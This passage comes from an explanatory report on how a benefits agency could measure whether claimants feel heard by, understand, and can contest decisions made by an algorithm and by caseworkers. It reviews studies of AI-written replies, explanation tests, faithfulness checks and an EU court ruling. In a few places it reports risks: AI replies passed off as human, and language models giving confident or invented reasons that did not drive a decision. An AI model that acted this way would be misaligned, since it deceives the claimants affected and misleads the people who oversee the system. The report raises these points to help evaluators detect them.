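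Roos and colleagues then cut the scale to eight statements by dropping five that nearly duplicated others and three that correlated weakly with the rest. A single factor fitted these eight well, with a comparative fit index of 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The single factor also fitted the responses in a second study, in which 1,000 people living in the United States recalled a conversation where they had wanted to make a point or get something done.

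This is good evidence that the eight statements measure one thing, but weaker evidence that feeling heard has no separable parts, because removing statements that correlate poorly with the others makes a single factor more likely. One of the discarded statements said that the two people looked at things differently. Its poor fit suggests that someone can disagree with a listener and still feel heard, which is encouraging for an agency that has to refuse people.

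One respondent's answers might look like this. Two of the statements are negative, so the researcher reverses them by subtracting the answer from 6.

| Item | Component | Statement, paraphrased | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Central | I felt heard | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Voice | I could say what I really wanted to | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | Attention | The other person cared more about themselves than about what I said | 2 | 4 |
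| 6 | Attention | The other person listened | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | Empathy | The other person tried to see it from my side | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | Empathy | The other person was insensitive to my thoughts and feelings | 2 | 4 |
| 13 | Respect | The other person treated me with respect | 5 | 5 |
| 15 | Common ground | We understood each other | 3 | 3 |

The scores add up to 31, and 31 ÷ 8 = 3.9.

The American study's average of 3.51 is a poor benchmark for a benefits interview, because a caseworker has a good deal of authority over a claimant. People who described a conversation between equals averaged 3.63, while those who said the other person had more authority averaged 3.24. The agency would do better to compare its two systems with each other than with conversations between friends and colleagues.

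Roos and colleagues suggest using the central statement alone for a large survey. It accounts for about half the variance in the full score, so it needs a bigger sample, and they advise against using it to judge a single person.

### What the scale predicts, and what it leaves out

The strongest results concern whether people want to talk to the same person again. In the American study, the less heard people felt, the more they intended to avoid another conversation, and the feeling heard scale alone accounted for 38% of the variance in that intention. Demographic details and facts about the relationship accounted for 22%, and adding the feeling heard score raised this to 42%. Adding seven more scales, on things such as trust and intimacy, raised it by only another 3 percentage points. People who felt heard were also more inclined to enter the next conversation with an open mind. However,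 people reported these intentions minutes after recalling how the last conversation went, and nobody tracked what they did afterwards.

The scale contains no statement about effort, but almost half of the Dutch respondents who had felt heard mentioned it when they explained why in their own words. They said the other person had acted, promised to act or helped them get what they came for. Among those who had not felt heard, 23% mentioned a lack of effort. One had been sent from one place to another by people who then broke their agreements.

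Roos and colleagues left effort out because research on procedural justice suggests that people can feel heard without getting what they want, and vice versa. That seems right by definition, but their own data show how hard the two are to separate in practice. In their second study, whether people had achieved their goals in the conversation correlated with feeling heard at 0.75. The correlation can't show which caused which, but a good result probably makes claimants feel more heard, just as it raises fairness ratings, so the agency should take this measurement before the decision too.

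The agency could also add a few questions about effort and score them separately, such as whether the caseworker did what she said she would and whether the claimant had to repeat her story to a second person. The answers would show the agency something it could fix, which a general score of 3.2 does not.

### Adapting it to an agency or an algorithm

Roos and colleagues built the scale for conversations between people. They say that feeling heard by a government or another institution may be different and needs its own research, although good conversations with an institution's staff might also make people feel heard by the institution. They also call for further validation in applied settings, among children, and among people from non-Western backgrounds.

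The first difficulty is the wording. In System B, "the other person" could mean the caseworker who held the interview, a colleague who signed the refusal or the agency as a whole, while in System A there is no other person. Before it collects any scores, the agency should meet with some claimants and ask them what each statement means to them.

Even clearly worded statements may work differently for a program than for a person. Suppose a claimant believes that no computer can see things from her side or share an understanding with her. Under System A she answers 1 to both of those statements and otherwise gives the same answers as the respondent above. Her total falls from 31 to 27, and her average from 3.9 to 3.4, although she felt equally free to speak and equally respected. The half-point drop may be a real part of what it is like to be heard by a machine, or it may reflect her opinion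 of computers in general. Researchers test for this problem by checking measurement invariance, which means that the statements relate to the underlying feeling in the same way in both groups. Without it, the agency can't safely compare the two averages. Roos and colleagues checked it tentatively between two sets of answers from the same Dutch sample, but that is a much easier test than comparing a caseworker with a program.

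The factor analysis also needs repeating for agencies. In an ordinary conversation, one listener supplies the attention, empathy and respect, which may be why people don't tell them apart. In an agency, the form determines how much a claimant can say, a caseworker asks the questions and somebody else may write the letter. Claimants could easily rate the three components differently, and a single average would then hide which part of the process had failed.

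The agency should also check that the score rises when caseworkers listen better. It could have caseworkers ask a random half of claimants two follow-up questions about their statements, then see whether those claimants score higher. Roos and colleagues did something similar in a laboratory study of 74 people, which tried to change how heard people felt by having them communicate by voice or text.

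### Voice before and after the decision

In *Voice, control, and procedural justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested whether people value voice only because it might get them a better result. They had 179 undergraduates work towards a goal that an experimenter set. Some students could give their views before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and the rest not at all. Students who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest. But those who spoke afterwards, when it was too late to change the goal, still judged it fairer than those who never spoke did.

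The design separates two benefits of voice. The difference between speaking after the decision and not speaking measures the benefit of being able to express oneself. The difference between speaking before the decision and speaking after it measures the added benefit of a chance to influence it. Suppose the agency ran the same experiment with the feeling heard scale, and claimants averaged 2.8 with no statement, 3.2 with a statement after the decision and 3.8 with one before it. Then 0.4 points would come from speaking and 0.6 from the chance to affect the result.

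The middle condition is also a warning, because it raised fairness ratings with comments that could change nothing. An agency could do the same by putting a comment box at the end of its refusal letter and throwing the comments away. (An appeal also lets people speak after a decision, but it can change the result.)

Giving people a say doesn't always work. Robert Folger, another psychologist who studied voice, found that people who have had a say and then keep getting a bad result can resent it more than people who never had a say, which he called a frustration effect. A likely reason is that the invitation to speak raises their hopes, and they later conclude that it was a sham. Lind and colleagues' students were doing a small laboratory task and had little reason to suspect this. Claimants have much more at stake and may deal with the agency for years, so an agency that tests a new hearing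 should survey them again after the decision, and preferably after their next claim.

### Replies from an AI

An algorithm can now write the reply as well as make the decision. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked participants to describe a complex situation they were dealing with, then gave each of them a reply written by either a person or an AI. The replies were labelled as human or AI independently of who had written them. Participants felt more heard when an AI had written the reply, but less heard when the reply was labelled as AI.

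People felt equally heard by AI and human replies when the labels were true, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, a later study of compassion ratings. If the effects of writing and labelling simply add up, the gain from the AI's writing must have been about the same size as the loss from the AI label, since the two cancelled out.

An AI reply passed off as a person's therefore gets the highest score. An agency that tested several kinds of letter and kept the one with the best feeling-heard score could end up choosing one that deceives people. Only correctly labelled replies belong in a comparison between System A and System B.

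The people who wrote the human replies had no special training, according to a news release from USC, the researchers' university. *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support after verbal harassment, did include experts. People felt more heard after replies from language models (5.43 on average) than from human experts (4.15) or non-experts (4.39). Expertise evidently doesn't guarantee that a written reply will make someone feel heard.

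Yin and colleagues suggest that their AI did well partly because it stuck to emotional support, while people offered more practical suggestions. Emotional support may well be the better reply to someone with a personal problem. But a claimant whose file contains the wrong income needs somebody to correct it. A long, sympathetic letter that leaves the error in place could still score well on a scale that has no statement about effort.

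### What the label does

Later experiments have mostly confirmed the label effect, though it is often small. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 participants rated advice for emotional empathy. They gave an average of 3.08 to advice labelled as AI-written and 3.41 to advice labelled as human-written, and the gap was about the same whether an AI or a human had actually written it.

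*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* compared advice labelled "human", "AI" and "human + AI", with 1,050 people in the first study. They rated the "human + AI" advice as no more empathic than the "AI" advice, and both about a quarter of a standard deviation below the "human" advice. In the court experiments, by contrast, having a human judge consult an algorithm closed most of the gap in perceived fairness. This may be because people knew the judge had the final say, whereas "human + AI" could describe a doctor who glanced at a finished text. Or AI involvement may reduce perceived empathy more than perceived fairness, because people can accept a computer's help with a calculation but not with sympathy. Neither set of experiments settles which explanation is right, so an agency that expects its caseworkers to make claimants feel heard should test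 the exact sentence it will use to describe their role.

People also don't always choose the source whose responses they rate higher. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose whether a human or an AI would respond to them. Across four studies, they picked the human 57% to 62% of the time, according to *The AI Empathy Paradox*, an article on Inzlicht's website. Yet they rated the AI's responses higher, including for making them feel heard. If most claimants avoid System A's chat service, high scores from those who use it don't mean that the others would feel heard there.

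Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested this more directly. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI. The researchers randomly assigned them to one, told them which, and had them exchange messages for five minutes. Only those who had preferred the AI rated its support as better than a human's. This held in an analysis that combined GPT-4o with the much newer Claude Opus 4.6. Claimants rarely get to choose who handles their claim, so the agency should ask them beforehand whether they would prefer a person or an AI and report the results for each group. A single average would depend on the mix of preferences in the sample.

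Scores may also shift as people get used to AI. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six experiments on support after minor unpleasant encounters, such as a rude remark. People worried less about being judged by an AI than by a human. They also expected little empathy from the AI, and it was more likely than a human to exceed their expectations. Less fear of judgment could be valuable to a benefits agency, since shame may stop claimants from mentioning a debt or an illness that bears on their claim. But the AI's advantage in exceeding expectations could fade once people come to expect sympathy from machines, as Raveendhran and Foulk acknowledge. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, found that talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one again, whether or not they had wanted it the first time. Because scores could move in either direction,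 the agency can't rely on one survey for years.

These experiments mostly concern emotional support, where the replier, whether a stranger or a chatbot, has no power over the person and little to give or refuse. I would expect a claimant to care more about being refused than about whether the letter is labelled as coming from a person or an AI, but no experiment here tests this.

### Feeling heard and being heard

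All the scores so far come from the speaker. Pollmann and Finkenauer, who study understanding in couples, point out that researchers assess a feeling of being understood within one person. To find out whether the speaker really was understood, they would also need to know what the listener took from the conversation.

Reis, Lemay and Finkenauer (2017), in *Toward understanding understanding*, review research comparing people's perceptions of being understood with actually being understood, and conclude that the two are only modestly related. *Feeling known predicts relationship satisfaction* (2024) likewise notes that beliefs about how well partners know each other often fail to predict how well they do. Most of this evidence concerns close relationships, where people have years to discover a misunderstanding. A claimant may have only a single twenty-minute interview, and there is little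 reason to think she would be better at judging whether she had been understood.

Participants' ratings of a discussion can move in the opposite direction from the record of what they said. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes experiments with a program that joined group discussions. Participants went on to express a wider range of arguments, which seems to make a discussion more representative. But in the second experiment they rated the discussion as less representative in three of the four versions, by 0.15 to 0.19 points. A researcher with only the ratings would have concluded that the program narrowed the debate.

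One way to measure whether claimants are understood is to have the caseworker summarize the claimant's case in two or three sentences before deciding, then have the claimant mark anything wrong or missing. The measure is the share of summaries that need no correction. System A can produce a summary too, but a language model could write an excellent one that the program deciding the claim never uses. The test therefore shows that a person or program took in the information, but not that the information was used in the decision.

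### Checking the reasons and the decisions

The agency can also check whether its reasons deal with what people said. Two assessors read each claimant's statement and list the points that matter under the rules. They then read the decision letter and mark each point as answered, merely mentioned or absent. "We have carefully considered your statement about your hours" mentions the point without answering it. "We used your April payslip because the rules require a full month at the new hours" is an answer, even if an unwelcome one. The basic score is:

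coverage = relevant points answered ÷ relevant points raised

The share of points that get an answer can change depending on how the agency averages it. Suppose one claimant raises a single point and gets an answer, while another raises nine and gets answers to three. Pooling the points gives 4 ÷ 10 = 40%. Averaging the two claimants' own scores gives (100% + 33%) ÷ 2 = 67%. Averaging by claimant is better for judging how the agency treats people, because those who write the most don't dominate the figure, while pooling is better for estimating how much information gets lost.

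Coverage is easy to fake because, after the agency refuses a claim, a language model can draft a polished answer to every point in seconds, including points that had no chance of changing the outcome. The agency therefore needs to test the decision itself.

For this it can prepare several versions of the same claim. The original should lead to a refusal. A second version adds evidence that should turn it into a grant under the rules, such as an employer's letter confirming the cut in hours. A third adds something sympathetic but irrelevant, such as the claimant's long record of voluntary work. System A can process all three versions, since a fixed program won't remember the others. A caseworker would recognise the file, so each version has to go to a different caseworker, chosen at random. With 100 such claims, the results might be:

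| Version of the claim | Correct decision | Granted by System A | Granted by System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Refuse | 5 | 10 |
| With relevant new evidence | Grant | 25 | 80 |
| With an irrelevant, sympathetic detail | Refuse | 5 | 20 |

Relevant evidence raises System A's grant rate by 20 percentage points and System B's by 70. If System A uses only the numbers on the form and not the attached letter, that would explain most of the difference, and improving the tone of its replies wouldn't fix it. The caseworkers listen far better, but irrelevant detail also raises their grant rate by 10 points. The agency should report the effects of both relevant evidence and irrelevant detail, because a decision-maker swayed by every statement would score very well on relevant evidence alone. It could also add a fourth version that gives the relevant evidence in clumsy or misspelt sentences,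 to check that being heard doesn't depend on writing well.

The test covers only the kinds of evidence the agency thought to include. It uses paper files, so it leaves out the interview, where a good caseworker might have asked about the hours unprompted. It also can't show whether anyone considered a point that rightly made no difference, such as a cut in hours when the claimant has too much in savings to qualify. In that case, the reasons in the letter are better evidence, so the agency needs both checks.

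It can then set the results beside the feeling heard scores. Suppose it surveys 200 refused claimants and counts an average of 4 or more as feeling heard:

| | Letter answered the main point | Letter did not |
|---|---|---|
| Felt heard | 70 | 40 |
| Did not feel heard | 40 | 50 |

The correlation between getting an answer and feeling heard is only 0.19. For the 40 claimants who got an answer and still did not feel heard, the agency might try a phone call before the decision or a plainer letter. The 40 who felt heard without getting an answer are harder to find, because they are unlikely to complain and would count as successes in a satisfaction survey.

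## Measuring whether people understand a decision

A claimant may be unable to say why she was refused money even if the refusal letter answers every point she raised. Suppose the agency pays single people who earn less than £1,200 a month and have less than £10,000 in savings. It refuses a single claimant whose file shows earnings of £1,350 and savings of £4,000, and writes that her income is above the £1,200 limit. The informational justice items in the fairness scales would measure whether she found this explanation thorough and candid, but she could find it both and still misunderstand it.

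### What there is to understand

The claimant can learn from this letter why her claim was refused, but not how the system works in general, because the agency left out the savings limit. She also has to work out for herself what she can do about the refusal. She can make a new claim if her employer has cut her hours since then, or contest the old decision if the £1,350 was wrong all along. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes contesting as a backward-looking ability, because its aim is to alter a past decision.

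*The explanation dialogues* (2025) examines what experts expect from explanations under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It treats knowing how the model works and why it reached a decision as preconditions for contesting that decision. It also notes that people who got what they wanted may still want to check that the decision was lawful, fair and accurate. The agency should therefore test whether some of the claimants it pays understand their decisions, since someone whose payment was based on the wrong income may have to repay it later.

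General understanding can also include the choices behind a system. A Universal Credit claimant whose two paydays fell in one monthly window might want to know both the total income counted and why officials chose to count it that way. Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argue that people need explanations of such choices to contest a system's design. They also say that researchers still need to develop ways to evaluate these explanations.

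Caseworkers and claimants need to understand different things. A caseworker sees hundreds of recommendations and has to recognise the ones likely to be wrong, so it helps her to know how the algorithm works in general. A claimant usually sees one decision and needs to know what it was based on and whether she can change it. High comprehension scores among caseworkers are therefore no evidence that claimants understand their decision letters. Most of the experiments below provide little direct evidence about how well people understand decisions about themselves, because participants either made decisions or studied other people's applications.

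### Five measures

The agency could test the refused claimant in five ways, which the table lists from the least to the most demanding.

| Measure | Sample question | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | How well do you understand why we refused your claim, from 1 to 7? | No right answer |
| Comprehension quiz | Which of these led to the refusal: your income, your savings, your rent or your age? | 25% |
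| Predicting a new case | Another single claimant earns £1,100 and has £12,000 in savings. Would we grant or refuse the claim? | 50% |
| Finding the decisive change | Which of these would have led us to grant your claim: £200 less income, £2,000 less in savings, £100 more rent or none of them? | 25% |
| Spotting a planted error | One of the 20 entries in this copy of your file may be wrong. Which one, if any? | About 5% |

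Scores on the last four aren't directly comparable, because guessing produces more right answers on some than on others. A common correction is:

corrected score = (share right − share expected from guessing) ÷ (1 − share expected from guessing)

A claimant who gets 75% of the prediction questions right has a corrected score of (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 50%. On a quiz with four options per question, 62.5% would give the same corrected score. The formula assumes that people who don't know the answer choose at random. But a misleading letter can make them score below the guessing rate, so the agency should treat a negative corrected score as a warning about the letter.

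Self-ratings are easy to collect, and they are the right measure if the agency wants to know whether claimants feel lost. But people who ticked boxes at random would average 4 out of 7, which could be mistaken for moderate understanding. A claimant who wrongly thinks her savings ruled her out can also sincerely rate her understanding as 7.

A comprehension quiz is scored by the share of questions a claimant answers correctly. The agency should take the correct answers from the grounds on which the system actually decided, not from the letter. If they come from the letter, claimants can score well by copying it, and a claimant who believes a letter that misstates those grounds will get full marks.

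People can also pass a quiz by using general knowledge, since anyone would expect a high income to count against a benefit claim. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, a study of university admissions, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) dealt with this by hiding the names of some facts about each applicant. They asked, for example, how raising "Unnamed Attribute 1" from 40 to 70 would affect the algorithm's decision, so participants could answer only from what they had learned about the algorithm.

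Asking people to predict the system's decision on a new case, which researchers call forward simulation, tests general understanding. The refused claimant would probably get the sample question wrong, because nobody told her about the savings limit. Her wrong answer would show that the letter doesn't fully explain the system, but she may still know everything she needs to about her own refusal. The agency also has to choose the test cases carefully. System A grants 58% of claims, so on a typical set someone who always answers "grant" will get 58% right without understanding anything. Using equal numbers of grants and refusals lowers that score to 50%.

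Asking a claimant which change would have altered the result is closer to testing knowledge she can use. A harder version asks her to mark each of four changes as enough or not enough to alter the result, which reduces the chance of guessing all four correctly to 1 in 16. Neither version tests whether she can spot errors in the recorded facts. She may know that £200 less income would have got her the grant, but not notice that the £1,350 recorded as her income includes pay from a job she has left.

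A planted-error test measures whether claimants can spot wrong information in their files. The agency could give 100 claimants a copy of their file with the income changed, and another 100 an unchanged copy. If 60 people in the first group and 15 in the second mark the income as wrong, the agency should report both figures, because someone who marks everything as wrong would also catch the planted error. It should also check the 15 files marked in the second group, since those people may have found real mistakes.

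This test depends heavily on what the agency discloses. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) points out that people typically know only the information they entered themselves, so they can't see that a database contains a duplicate entry or a record belonging to someone with the same name. If the agency never shows claimants the income it used, almost nobody will find a mistake in it, however well they understand the rules. The paper also proves that a person can contest a decision over such an error only if they can prove the true values and the model would decide differently with them. The agency could therefore plant some errors that change the result and some that don't, then ask claimants which ones matter.

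The agency has to tell participants that the copy may contain a deliberate mistake and that nothing they mark will harm their claim. People who know this will look harder than someone opening a real letter, so the test probably overstates how many errors claimants would find at home. Participants may also spot a wrong income because they know what they earn, without understanding how the agency used it.

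### Tested understanding and trust

Cheng and colleagues used several of these measures together. They trained an algorithm that sorted applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept, using 15 facts about each. They then randomly assigned 199 people on Mechanical Turk to one of five web pages. One page only listed the facts the algorithm considered. The other four combined two design choices:

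- A "white-box" page included a chart of how the weighted facts added up to the decision, while a "black-box" page showed only the facts and the decision.
- On an interactive page, participants could change an applicant's details and watch the decision update, while on a static page they could only browse fixed examples.

Everyone then took a 12-question test, with a bonus for right answers. Three questions were about the unnamed facts, four asked which change would help an applicant most, and five asked participants to predict the algorithm's decisions. Participants also rated their own understanding and their trust in the algorithm from 1 to 7.

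| Page | Right answers out of 12 | Self-rated understanding | Trust | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of facts only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Black-box, static | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| White-box, static | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| Black-box, interactive | 6.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| White-box, interactive | 7.5 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 11.9 |

The best page raised the test score by 2.9 questions, but participants trusted the algorithm about as much as those who had seen only the list. (The static black-box page's gain of 0.55 questions could easily be due to chance, although the paper's text reports it as significant.) The trust estimates have standard errors of about 0.26, so the study can't rule out a change of up to half a point. It does show that people can learn a good deal about an algorithm without trusting it much more. Their comments suggest why. Some disliked the idea of a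 machine making the final decision, and one wanted to make their case to an admissions officer in person.

Trust is a poor substitute for a test of understanding, because a claimant who understands the algorithm better may have found a good reason to distrust it. An explanation hasn't necessarily failed if it doesn't raise trust scores.

Self-ratings measured understanding better than trust did, but they reflected only one of the two improvements. Interactive pages raised both the test score and the self-rating. White-box pages raised the score by about one question compared with black-box pages but had no clear effect on the self-rating. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart made participants aware of how complicated the algorithm was, so they underestimated how much they had learned.

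Participants with a bachelor's degree got about one more question right but didn't rate their understanding higher. Those who were more comfortable with technology gave higher ratings but didn't score better. An agency that relied on self-ratings could easily overlook claimants who are comfortable with technology but have misunderstood their letters.

The test itself affected some participants' trust. They said they couldn't trust an algorithm that used facts with hidden names, although the researchers had hidden the names only for the test. The agency should therefore measure trust before asking such questions.

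### The illusion of understanding

People often believe they know how something works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for this illusion in people who had read explanations of an algorithm.

Their participants imagined lending money through a website where an algorithm predicted each borrower's risk of default. A table showed 16 loan requests, with red shading on the facts that raised the predicted risk and blue shading on those that lowered it. In the larger study, 107 online participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at five points:

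| When they rated their understanding | Average rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the algorithm worked | 4.61 |
| After taking an eight-question test | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

Participants answered an average of 2.66 of the test's eight questions correctly. Six questions had five options and two had three, so guessing would produce about 6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3 = 1.9 correct answers. The score corrected for guessing is (2.66 − 1.9) ÷ (8 − 1.9), or roughly 13%. These participants had rated their understanding above the midpoint of the scale, and 72% gave a final rating lower than the one they gave after exploring the explanations.

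A researcher supervised another 40 participants. They spent more time on the tasks and lowered their ratings from 4.60 to 3.95 as soon as they had to write an explanation. Online participants also wrote explanations, but their ratings hardly changed until they saw their marks. Asking claimants to "explain the decision in your own words" may therefore correct their overconfidence only if they take the task seriously.

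The study is good evidence that self-ratings can be far too high, but weaker evidence that explanations cause this. Ratings were already at 4.33 before anyone had seen an explanation, and everyone who took the test had seen one, so the researchers couldn't measure how much participants had learned from them. The task was also harder than that of a claimant who wants to know about one refusal, because participants had to work out how the whole algorithm behaved from explanations of single predictions.

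### Predicting the AI and deciding with it

Understanding the algorithm is useful to caseworkers mainly because it should help them decide well. Many researchers test understanding and assume that better decisions will follow. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption with two experiments that used the same 24 photographs of food.

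In the first study, 183 people saw each plate's true fat content and an explanation from a simulated AI, then predicted whether the AI would class the plate as above a certain percentage of fat. This is a proxy task, because it stands in for the decision the AI is meant to support. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Eighteen had no AI, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 also saw an explanation.

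Both experiments compared two kinds of explanation. One showed four plates that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Participants who got explanations saw one kind for half the plates and the other kind for the rest.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
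| Real decision: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Explanations helped overall. Buçinca and colleagues report that people were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendation alone and 74% with an explanation as well. But when the AI was wrong, people did much better if they had seen four examples of similar plates. If the AI mistook churros for sweet potato fries, they could see that the examples didn't match the photograph.

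This difference didn't appear in the proxy task, where people predicted the AI equally well with either explanation, or in self-rated understanding during the real decisions. When participants had to choose which AI they trusted more, 65% chose the one with the ingredient lists, although those lists left them worse at catching its mistakes. Both experiments gave the same main results when repeated with almost the same design, which matters because the differences in trust are small.

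A likely reason for the mismatch is that people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can make a decision after only glancing at it. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people think aloud while making the decisions, eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the proxy task. Talking through the explanations may have made them pay more attention. The agency could run into the same problem if it tests draft letters by having claimants read them aloud and comment.

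An agency that wants to know whether an explanation helps its caseworkers should therefore measure their decisions, including how often they follow wrong advice. Prediction tests can help the agency find out why an explanation fails, but they can't replace that measurement. The experiment is less relevant to claimants, who don't make the decision. For them, knowing what the system did and why is a goal in itself, and it can also help them appeal.

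### Explanations written by language models

Language models can now turn a technical chart into a few clear paragraphs, which makes the difference between how well people feel they understand a decision and how well they do when tested more important. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts that explained algorithmic decisions in seven scenarios, with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised self-rated understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points on 5-point scales. People who had seen the fewest such charts before gained the most.

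The researchers did not test whether participants understood the decisions better. Those with the least experience may have gained most because they needed the most help or because they were the least able to notice a bad explanation, and self-ratings can't show which. Every participant also saw charts both with and without text, which may have exaggerated the difference. In the experiment by Binns and colleagues, explanation styles likewise mattered mainly to people who saw several.

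Truss and colleagues attribute part of the gain in trust to the gain in self-rated understanding. Feeling that one understands an algorithm could increase trust even if knowing more about it doesn't, which would reconcile this result with the admissions experiment, where test scores rose but trust did not. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary self-rated understanding independently or objectively measure what participants believed about the algorithms.

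Fluent text is a particular problem when the decision is wrong. *Explainable AI in Usable Privacy and Security* (2025) warns that language models can, in rare cases, confidently justify incorrect answers. It adds that lay people often agree with language models on specialist questions where experts are more likely to disagree. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants trusted the same biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones. An agency that chose its letters by how recipients rated their own understanding or trust might therefore choose misleading ones.

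### Checking an explanation against the actual grounds

An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the decision. Faithfulness is a property of the explanation, so surveying its readers cannot establish it. If System A decides the claim and a separate language model writes the letter, the language model may receive only the claimant's details and the result. It could then produce a plausible reason that played no part in the refusal.

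Researchers can check faithfulness by seeing whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) has a language model answer a question and explain its answer. A second model then predicts how the first will answer a related question in which some facts differ. If the second model predicts better with the explanation than without it, the explanation contains real information about the first model's behaviour. For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, the explanation has closed half the gap to perfect prediction:

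(85 − 70) ÷ (100 − 70) = 50%

The paper found that models' explanations of their own answers carried useful information of this kind for every model it evaluated, including information that an outside observer could not supply. Language models' explanations are evidently not all invented, though explanations that help on average can still be false in a particular case. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar test with both people and language models, and has them make predictions before and after seeing the explanations. The version with people is more relevant to a letter, because a claimant may be unable to use information that another model can extract.

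However, people can predict decisions correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose System A penalises certain postcodes where incomes happen to be high, but the letters give income as the reason. Readers would predict many decisions correctly while being wrong about the cause. To detect this, the agency needs to vary postcode and income separately.

Evaluators could take 100 refusals whose letters give income as the only reason, lower each recorded income to just below the limit and run System A again. If 70 become grants, income made the difference in those cases, and the other 30 letters were at best incomplete. Evaluators could then restore the incomes and change only the postcodes. If 12 refusals become grants, postcode also affected those decisions, although the letters didn't mention it. This method finds only the hidden grounds that evaluators think to vary, but it tests the decisions directly,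 so the results don't depend on how convincing the letters are.

Caseworkers in System B can also give reasons that don't reflect how they decided. A caseworker who approved the algorithm's refusal in ten seconds may write afterwards that she weighed all the evidence. Sending altered copies of the claim to other caseworkers shows what caseworkers respond to on average, but not why this particular caseworker refused it. The agency can check the algorithm's reasons far more easily if it keeps the version of System A that made the decision.

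### What the EU Court of Justice requires

In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on what people may demand when a computer makes a decision about them (case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment, and an Austrian court found that it had not given her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR guarantees.

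According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used, and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible. The Court suggested it could be appropriate to tell people how much a change in their data would have altered the result.

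The judgment sets a standard for the information and doesn't prescribe a test of comprehension or a pass mark. Even so, most of its requirements correspond to something an agency can measure:

| Requirement | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| The person can understand which data the organisation used | A quiz in which she picks the data used from a longer list |
| The person can understand how it used them | Asking which change would have altered the result |
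| The description covers the procedure actually applied | Changing the stated grounds and running the system again |
| The person can challenge the decision | A planted error that affects the result |

Self-ratings would test none of these. Asking people to predict decisions about others probably demands more than the Court does, since a claimant can understand how an organisation used her data without being able to reproduce the whole system. The planted-error test also depends on a separate GDPR right to see one's data and check that it is correct.

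Faithfulness was an issue in this case. The Austrian court that referred it saw clear signs that the information the customer had received was false. The information suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. She could have answered every question on a quiz about that information correctly and still not known why the operator refused her.

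A company can't avoid the duty just by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's right to know. An outside evaluator with similar access could run the faithfulness check even if the claimant never sees the algorithm.

The ruling concerns automated decisions, so it applies more clearly to System A than to System B, where a caseworker decides. If the agency added caseworkers and then stopped explaining how the algorithm reaches its recommendations, claimants could understand less about their refusals than they would under full automation.

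## Measuring whether people can get errors corrected

Suppose the refused claimant realises that the £1,350 in her file includes pay from a job she has left. She now knows the decision is wrong, but her claim is still refused. She has to find out how to appeal, send evidence and wait for someone to read it. Contestability is a decision subject's practical ability to challenge a decision and have an error corrected. Organisations usually measure it by counting appeals and successful appeals, because they already keep those records, but these counts leave out everyone who never appealed.

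### The appeal chain

Six things have to happen before an appeal corrects a wrong refusal, and the agency can measure each of them.

| Step | What to measure | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| She learns of the decision | Share of refused claimants who know about the refusal and their right to appeal | Phone a random sample two weeks later |
| She recognises a possible error | Share of wrongly refused claimants who think the decision may be wrong, and can say why | Recheck refusals, then interview those the agency got wrong |
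| She files an appeal | Share of those who recognise the error and appeal; hours and money spent | Interview people who appealed and people who didn't |
| She gets a real review | Share of appeals in which a new reviewer reads the evidence and can change the result | Case logs, minutes per appeal |
| She wins if she is right | Share of justified appeals that succeed | Give reviewers test appeals with known answers |
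| She gets the remedy in time | Share of successful claimants paid in full by a set date | Payment records |

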